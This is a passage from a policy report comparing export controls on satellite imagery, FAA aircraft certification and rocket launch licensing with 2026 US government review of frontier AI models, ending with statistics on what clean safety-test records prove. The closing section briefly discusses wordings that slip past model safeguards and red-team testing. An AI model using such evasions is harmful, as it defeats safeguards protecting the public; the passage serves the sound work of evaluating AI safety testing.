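| 3 | Nobody | As Tier 2, plus temporary conditions to protect security, initially for up to a year |

Images count as equivalent if a customer would accept one as a substitute for the other, considering sharpness, wavelengths and how often the satellite passes over. Commerce has seven days to choose a tier, and can move a satellite to a less restrictive tier as foreign competitors improve. In 2023 it eased conditions that had kept Tier 3 companies from selling their best images, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Twenty-three companies held licences in that tier.

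In a crisis, the secretary of defence or the secretary of state can have the Commerce Department order a Tier 2 or Tier 3 company to temporarily stop taking or distributing certain pictures. These companies must be ready to comply at any moment, use strong encryption on their systems, and give the government a named contact. Tier 1 companies are exempt because their customers could buy the same pictures abroad.

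The war in the Middle East has tested the idea behind this exemption. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration was pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. Such informal pressure can reach Tier 1 companies too, without the legal limits of a formal order. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported the official concern that Iran used commercial images to target American bases. But the restriction also keeps images from journalists who want to check the government's account of its own strikes.

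In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Iran was also getting help from Russia. Images that Russia passed privately to Iran would not count under the licensing rules, which define "available" as obtainable by someone other than a government. The rules therefore cover only what is on the market, which may be much less than an adversary can get from an ally.

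### The foreign-availability test

These cases support the view that a control works only while rivals cannot supply the same thing. This idea is old in American law. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how Congress came to recommend that officials consider whether a product is available abroad when they license exports. Under the 2018 act that Commerce cited against Anthropic, officials must also consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology before controlling it.

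Applying the test takes some judgement, because a foreign product may exist without being as good or as easy to get, as with encryption in the 1990s. A control can also be worth having for the delay it causes, even if a substitute is certain to arrive.

Published weights fail the test almost immediately, since copies spread abroad as PGP did. The government could try to stop a developer from publishing weights, but it might face a legal challenge like Bernstein's. The developer's case would be weaker than his, because programmers read source code to learn from one another and nobody reads billions of weights that way. A rule that also covered research papers or training code would be much harder to defend.

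The satellite case suggests that if Washington restricted American open models, some foreign companies would build on Chinese ones to avoid the paperwork. Under rules like those for satellite imaging, an American model no better than a published Chinese one would face few limits. A model better than anything published might face a delay with a fixed end date, which seems a sensible compromise.

Hosted models have more in common with imaging satellites, because the company keeps the machine and sells only what it produces. Judging by the imaging case, control can work as long as no foreign service is as good, which depends on how far closed models stay ahead of open ones. The case also suggests that companies should prepare for such orders so that they don't have to cut off every user, as Anthropic did in June.

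If satellites are a guide, slow and unpredictable licensing will drive away some foreign customers for frontier AI even if officials refuse almost nobody. The likely loss is easy to exaggerate, since Telesat was the only satellite customer that left for good. The history of encryption is a reason not to sell foreigners a deliberately weakened model. If that model were worse at finding software flaws, the flaws it missed would remain in foreign products that Americans also use. The developer could at least withdraw the weak model from all users at once, which nobody could do with export-grade ciphers.

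Chips pass the test best. In 2008 Van Atta and colleagues doubted that any controls on microelectronics could work, because production was spreading across Asia. But production of the best chips has since become concentrated among a few suppliers, and the Taiwanese and Dutch governments have cooperated with Washington. The American parts inside Thales's "ITAR-free" satellite also show how hard it can be to remove a specialised component from a supply chain. Still, as with satellites, controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry, and the imaging rules imply that Washington should relax its limits as Chinese chips catch up.

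Technical limits on chips will also become outdated, as the 40-bit limit did. Van Atta and colleagues warned that ordinary chips were becoming so resistant to radiation that they might soon meet the munitions list's definition of a military chip. Because one listed part brought a whole product under the arms rules, Japanese video games and European mobile phones could have needed State Department licences.

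## How aircraft and rocket launches are approved

Civil aviation regulators assess the product rather than the buyer. They must approve a new airliner's design, the factory that builds it and the individual aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Rocket launches have a newer system, which protects bystanders but lets operators risk their own rockets.

### From application to airworthiness directive

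A manufacturer begins by briefing the FAA on its design and applying for a type certificate. The two sides then settle the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. Most of the rules come from published regulations, but the FAA writes "special conditions" for features that the regulations do not cover. It can also grant exemptions, or accept a different safety measure if the manufacturer shows it works equally well. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the two sides settle the basis before the manufacturer draws up its test plans, so the company knows early what it has to prove. A bill that reached the U.S. Congress in February 2026 would have the FAA set expected timelines and turn the conditions it imposes most often into stable policy.

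The manufacturer next writes certification plans, which state how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA must agree that these methods are sound. Once prototypes exist, inspectors check that they match the drawings, because testing an aircraft that differs from the design would prove little about the design. The FAA then authorises and oversees the official flight tests. If the design meets the whole certification basis, the agency issues the type certificate. The FAA says certification usually takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a modified version of an existing one.

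A type certificate alone does not allow an aircraft to fly, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, and the factory needs a production certificate, which the FAA grants after auditing the factory's quality system. Under the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with a production certificate can get airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". The FAA therefore relies heavily on the factory to keep building to the approved design.

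If a danger appears after an aircraft enters service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the affected aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model for inspection. Investigators found that Boeing had left out four bolts at the factory. The design was sound, so the FAA limited production instead, capping it at 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025.

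### The one-in-a-billion rule

Before building an aircraft, the manufacturer lists what each system does and works out what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. Engineers call these outcomes failure conditions and sort them by severity. The worse the outcome, the rarer it has to be. The table uses the categories and figures from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

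| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10^-3 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

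The regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about once in a billion flight hours. If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total. At that rate, a particular catastrophic failure would be expected to occur 0.06 times, so it would probably never happen before the fleet is retired.

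The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally:

10^-6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

These were rough guesses. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it treats the number as an aid to engineering judgement. A calculation of 10^-9 does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that the failure can happen.

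Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Designers therefore add backups, and they must also account for backups that fail unnoticed. One method the FAA accepts is to multiply the backup's failure rate by the time between checks and keep the result at or below 1/1000. A backup valve that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

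### Common-cause failure

Suppose a flight control system has two channels, either of which can fly the aircraft, and each fails once in 10^5 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, ten times better than the rule requires. But some failures may strike both channels at once. If β is the share of failures that do so, and λ is the failure rate of one channel, then over an hour

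chance of losing both ≈ λ² + βλ

With β at 1%, the second term is 0.01 × 10^-5 = 10^-7. That makes the system a thousand times more likely to fail than in the first calculation, and puts it a hundred times over the limit. A third identical channel would not help if the same event disabled it too. To meet the 10^-9 limit, the engineers would have to reduce shared failures from one in a hundred failures to fewer than one in ten thousand.

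A common-cause failure occurs when a single event disables several systems that are meant to back each other up. The FAA's examples of such events include fire, loss of a shared power supply, a maintenance error and a faulty sensor that feeds several systems. Certification engineers look for these risks in the design. For example, they check whether the cables for both channels of a redundant system run through the same part of the aircraft.

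Testing would be very unlikely to reveal that redundant channels sometimes fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered channels that each fail at a rate of 10^-5 an hour and fail together at 10^-7. A hundred years of continuous testing would have only about one chance in twelve of showing a joint failure, and engineers who saw none might conclude that the channels were independent. Observing a single failure at a rate of 10^-9 an hour would take about 114,000 years on average.

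Software makes this worse because it does not wear out. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same input. Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams each write their own version. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard.

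Those programs failed on average about seven times in 10,000 inputs, so the experiment cannot show how often different versions of carefully written flight software fail together. Butler and Finelli accepted this limit and argued that no experiment of practical length could measure this for highly reliable software. Regulators therefore examine how a company designs and checks its software as well as how the finished product performs.

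### DO-178C

The main standard for that examination is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from catastrophe (level A) to no effect on safety (level E). Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the standard is an acceptable way to comply with the regulations but not the only one.

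The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. Engineers trace each requirement down to the code that carries it out, and trace code back to the requirements to find functions that none of them call for. They also measure how much of the program their tests exercise. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

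None of these objectives measures a failure rate. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the unstated argument behind DO-178C, which is roughly that software that meets the objectives deserves enough confidence for its level. They found that this argument holds only if a separate safety process has set the right level and the requirements for the wider system are right. DO-178C can give good assurance that a program meets its requirements, but little protection if those requirements are dangerous.

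### Delegation and the 737 MAX

American regulators have delegated some certification work since the 1920s. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees can check data, inspect aircraft and issue certain certificates for the FAA. The FAA argues that this multiplies its technical expertise and says it has never let companies certify themselves. The employees often know a new design better than any official, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

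Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as an amended version of an earlier 737, and the FAA certified it in March 2017. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two such sensors.

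On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. A faulty reading also repeatedly triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The rule against single failures should have prevented this, but it applies only to catastrophic failure conditions. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Certification therefore depended on a mistaken judgement about how people would behave. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

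Investigators found failures at both Boeing and the FAA. During development, Boeing had greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently. In 2020 the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, and that Boeing employees acting for the agency had conflicts of interest. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

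Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. This can be true only in a narrow sense. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS software moved the tail as its requirements specified, and the requirements were at fault. The crashes are strong evidence for the weakness that Holloway and Graydon identified.

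The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's new version of MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-nose event and can't overpower the pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made manufacturers disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Since 2022 companies have had to investigate and report any interference with those employees, who can talk to FAA officials at any time. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires certain manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and reducing hazards.

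The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers, because it has about 1,300 certification staff to cover nearly every civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the country. In February 2024, a panel of 24 experts required by the act made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA about safety culture and delegation. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA also tells manufacturers to check with pilots, and if necessary in simulators, that crews will respond to a failure as the analysis assumes. The agency considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so this part of certification still relies on judgement.

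### Launch licences

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, under rules called Part 450 that took effect in March 2021. It certifies the design of an airliner, but for a rocket it licenses the operation and limits the risk to the public. It measures that risk in expected casualties, the average number of bystanders who would die or be seriously injured per launch if the operator repeated the launch many times. Part 450 sets the limit at 0.0001 expected casualties per launch for the public as a whole, and at a one-in-a-million chance for any one person. If companies launched 200 rockets a year, each at the collective limit, they would cause about one casualty every 50 years on average.

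In simplified form, analysts calculate

expected casualties = sum over possible failures of (probability × casualty area × people per unit of area)

The casualty area is the area within which falling debris would hurt anyone present. Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of breaking up over land with one inhabitant per square kilometre, and its debris has a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 0.001 × 1 = 5 × 10^-5, which is half the limit. With ten inhabitants per square kilometre, it would be 5 × 10^-4, and the FAA would refuse the licence.

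The operator can choose how to reduce expected casualties, for example by making the rocket more reliable, flying over the sea, or clearing people from the area. Because a low average can still include a small chance of a very bad accident, Part 450 adds a test that assumes the rocket has already failed. If the expected casualties from a failure at some point in the flight are above 0.01, the operator needs a highly reliable flight safety system, typically one that destroys the rocket before it can reach a town.

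Older launch rules prescribed much of the equipment and method in detail. Part 450 mostly sets the required result and lets the applicant propose a method for the FAA to accept or reject. This suits a young industry in which companies build very different rockets, but it can lead to long negotiations over what counts as proof. Companies complained about the delays, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to revise the rules.

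Launch licensing also allows for failures that would be unacceptable in aviation. SpaceX lost several Starship rockets on licensed test flights in 2025, and the FAA let it fly again after reviewing the losses. Congress has barred the agency until 2028 from regulating most aspects of passenger safety on private spacecraft, so passengers sign a statement that they understand the risk. The numerical limits are meant to protect people under the flight path, who have given no such consent.

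### Mutual recognition

An airline can fly to another country without having its aircraft certified again, because under the Chicago Convention of 1944 countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if they were issued under standards that meet an international minimum. To sell a new design abroad, the manufacturer usually needs the importing country's regulator to validate the type certificate. Agreements between regulators shorten this step. Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, the importing side accepts much of the other's work and concentrates on novel or difficult features.

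Regulators can recognise each other's approvals only if their rules are close enough, and aligning those rules takes a long time. The FAA and European regulators harmonised their safety assessments in the 1980s, but the Europeans kept a "hazardous" category that the Americans did not formally adopt until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Aviation Today (2017) reported that Europe's guidance on DO-178C had taken two years of work with the FAA and industry, and that European officials hoped it would lead to more mutual recognition.

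The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how quickly regulators can stop trusting another regulator's judgment. China grounded the aircraft the day after the Ethiopian crash, and Europe followed a day later. The FAA still considered it safe at that point and did not ground it until March 13, 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then did its own review of the redesigned aircraft and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

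### Machine learning on board

A neural network is hard to fit into DO-178C. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to a requirement, but no requirement explains why one of the network's weights is 0.31 rather than 0.29. Measuring how much of the code the tests run also helps little, because the code that multiplies the weights has few branches. One camera image may run nearly all of it, and the network could still misread the next. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning work, accepts that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

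The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. According to Airways, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters for certification because a type certificate covers a particular design, and a network that keeps learning may soon differ from the version the FAA examined. The FAA prefers to introduce AI gradually. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that the agency planned to have applicants disclose any use of AI early and to involve its own staff directly in such projects.

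Europe has gone further in writing rules. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI for a three-month consultation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them as a team (Level 2), and is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a collection of data. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation, and would deal with generative AI later. The work is also meant to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

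A newer EASA concept paper extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to Level 3 "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The paper was still a proposal in September, when EASA (2026) briefed Asian and Pacific regulators on its approach. In its roadmap, EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's roadmap gives no dates, according to Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

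Researchers have not settled how to produce the evidence that either regulator would need. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report on work that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. Researchers have mathematically proved safety properties of an experimental network of about 300 neurons for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions, but the method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

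Levy and Perl propose a statistical method instead. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Testers would then make many small random changes to an input and record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. They would fit a normal curve to those scores and use it to calculate the chance of an error. On the small ACAS Xu networks, this method came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

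That result is encouraging for moderate failure rates. But an estimate of a rate near 10^-9 would depend on the far end of the fitted curve, where the testers have no data, and Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks. And because the testers vary inputs they already have, they could miss a whole type of situation, such as a snow-covered runway, that is absent from their collection.

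## Government review of AI models before release

A regulator must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but American law does not require such approval for AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, instead invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. Several members of Congress want to make approval compulsory.

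### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the review. Officials must develop a classified benchmark to test what a model can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others, but does not need their consent.

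Officials must also design a voluntary framework with developers. A company that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The company also works with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before everyone else. A bank or power company could use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have the same tool.

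The order's 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on October 1, officials could have it from September 1, and the developer would choose when to release it to the public.

A high score on the benchmark makes a model eligible for review, but the order doesn't specify what result should stop a release. If officials found a serious danger on day 29, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would allow the developer to refuse.

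Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Commerce could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic's two models ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have sued on the basis of the no-licensing clause alone.

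### The 90-day draft and the unpublished framework

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but cancelled the event. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and David Sacks had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

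Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). But executives at several of the largest companies told the White House that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. The signed version set the period at 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult. Politico described the shorter period as a victory for the industry, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

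The framework was due by August 1. Two days later, a White House official said it had been ready on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration shared it only with companies taking part in the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that outsiders did not know how officials would choose trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify.

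Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers who knew the questions could train their models on them and foreign spies would learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the procedure is also secret, even though publishing the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and the steps after a bad result would reveal little about the tests. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

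The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge which models meet it, because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would fix much of the secrecy problem without exposing the test questions, though adding an assessor would take up some of the 30 days.

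The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. A major developer could refuse to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find a danger. The order also provides no new money. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target for spies.

### How voluntary the reviews have been

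The best-documented reviews took place before the framework was finished. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials and, at their request, limited its June 26 release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days after the limited release. On July 21, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. According to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a White House meeting on the framework on August 4.

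The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these reviews are voluntary only in name. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview two weeks after Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market, then waited for approval. The think tank warns that an administration could secretly favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election, though it has no evidence that either has happened. The more serious problem is that the government can delay a release without a statute, a published standard or a right of appeal, as the GPT-5.6 case shows.

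McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) warns developers that the voluntary process may also become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. A victim's lawyer could then argue that a developer was negligent in skipping the review.

In September the White House added a second voluntary scheme. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord promising internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model may be released.

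### Proposals for binding approval

On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI went further than the order and called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. None of the proposals for binding rules is law.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | What the decision rests on |
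|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Developer, after government review | Classified cyber benchmark and up to 30 days' access |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced | New regulator in Commerce | Evaluation; release requires approval |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revision) | Introduced in July, since revised | New regulator in Commerce | Evaluation; government can block dangerous models |
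| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | New regulator in Commerce | Evaluation, partly by officials placed in companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, under revision | A court | Government proof of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Drug-approval model | Idea only | A regulator | Developer's proof of safety |

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, which would in effect write into law what the administration already does. However, a licensing law would require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas the order lets them release it if officials say nothing.

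The FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill on July 23. That version relied on risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would have little guidance on when to block one.

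Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. In September, Senate negotiators had been working on a different bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

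These bills will expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators would need no licence. This standard would protect developers well against arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But officials would struggle to meet it, because the developer holds most of the evidence and "imminent" may exclude a danger that depends on what a future user does.

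Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, has raised the idea of requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must. Under American drug law, the company pays for the trials and submits the results, and the Food and Drug Administration aims to decide most applications for new drugs within about ten months of accepting them, or six for urgent ones. A company that is refused can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. A ten-month wait could use up most of an AI model's head start over open-weight models. Drug law also has a faster procedure that may suit AI better. A company must apply to the agency before testing a new drug on people, but it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would let officials veto a release, but only within a set time.

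The policy analyst Martijn Rasser, who wrote about the 24-hour scramble before the Fable 5 shutdown, wants a dedicated agency with graded remedies between doing nothing and switching a model off. These might resemble the steps that ended the shutdown, when vetted users regained access first and Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. If an agency could have responded on June 12 by ordering a better classifier, a limit on bulk queries or a pause for unverified accounts, most customers could probably have kept working. The agency would need staff who can tell within hours which remedy is enough. Because graded remedies make intervention easier, it might intervene more often than a government whose only option was a shutdown.

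The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. A right to sue is of little use if a case takes two years and the model is out of date after one. An effective appeal would therefore need its own deadline and a judge with the security clearance to see the NSA's results.

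### What carries over from certification

The most useful feature of aircraft certification is probably that the regulator and manufacturer agree early on what the manufacturer must prove. The June order provides for no such agreement. A developer could train a model for months without knowing what the NSA will measure, although it can ask officials about a model in development.

Checking that the product matches the approved design would be easier for AI than for aircraft, because every copy of a model's weights is identical. An inspector can compare two copies by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each file, so nothing like a factory inspection is necessary. If even one weight differs, the codes almost certainly will too. But the weights are only part of the product. A model with a web browser, more time to reason or weaker filters can do things that the same weights could not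 do in the test, so an approval would also have to specify the tools and safeguards.

Frequent updates make pre-release review harder. Certifying a modified aircraft takes years, while an AI company may change a model's filters or training several times in a few months. Fully reviewing each change would be unworkable, but exempting updates would let a company add a dangerous ability after approval. The law would need a test for significant changes, such as a set increase in a capability benchmark score, and spot checks on changes the developer judges to be minor.

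Approval before release is most valuable when a release cannot be undone. If a hosted model proves dangerous, its developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did. Regulators can therefore let a few organisations use a hosted model first and widen access as evidence accumulates, which is roughly what happened with GPT-5.6. Published weights cannot be recalled, so there is a strong case for reviewing them more strictly. Compulsory review of weights would also raise the free-speech questions from the encryption cases most directly, because developers would need the government's permission to publish.

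Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test. The requirement also would not cover a company's internal use of a model, even if that lasted for months before release.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a regulator puts a series of requests to a model and counts the dangerous answers. If each answer is dangerous with probability p, and the trials are independent, then

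chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

A tester who sees no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

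p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure imply a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This means that if the true failure rate were above that limit, the test would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

A million clean trials would be a large test, and would support a failure rate below 3 in a million. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, this still allows

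10^9 × 3 × 10^-6 = 3,000 dangerous answers a day

To show that the model fails no more than once a day on average, testers would need three billion trials without a failure, which is as many queries as the model answers in three days. To show that it fails no more than once a year, they would need about 1.1 trillion, or three years of traffic. In general, the test has to be three times as large as the amount of use in which the regulator would accept an average of one failure.

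Testers also have to judge the answers. One expert spending a minute on each would take about eight working years to judge a million, so testers mostly use software or another model. If that judge misses half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Even with a judge that misses none, finding one real failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule is still useful for checking moderate claims. A developer that says its filter fails less than once in 10,000 attempts should be able to show about 30,000 clean trials, and a regulator can repeat them in an afternoon. But the rule holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and p stays the same. Adversaries break the second condition because they choose their questions. Suppose one ordinary request in ten million uses a wording that always gets past the safeguards. A million randomly chosen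 trials would miss it about 90% of the time, and the testers would report a rate below 3 in a million. If someone then posted the wording online and 10,000 people each used it once a day, the model would give 10,000 dangerous answers a day, more than three times what the clean record seemed to allow.

Aircraft engineers rarely face deliberate attempts to cause failure in certification, because parts do not choose when to fail, but people who want to misuse an AI model will look for ways around its safeguards. A test by experts who try hard to break those safeguards is therefore more informative than a far larger random sample, although it does not provide a failure rate. If a team finds nothing in 1,000 hours, a regulator learns only that the safeguards resisted that team for that long, and another team may break them on the first day.

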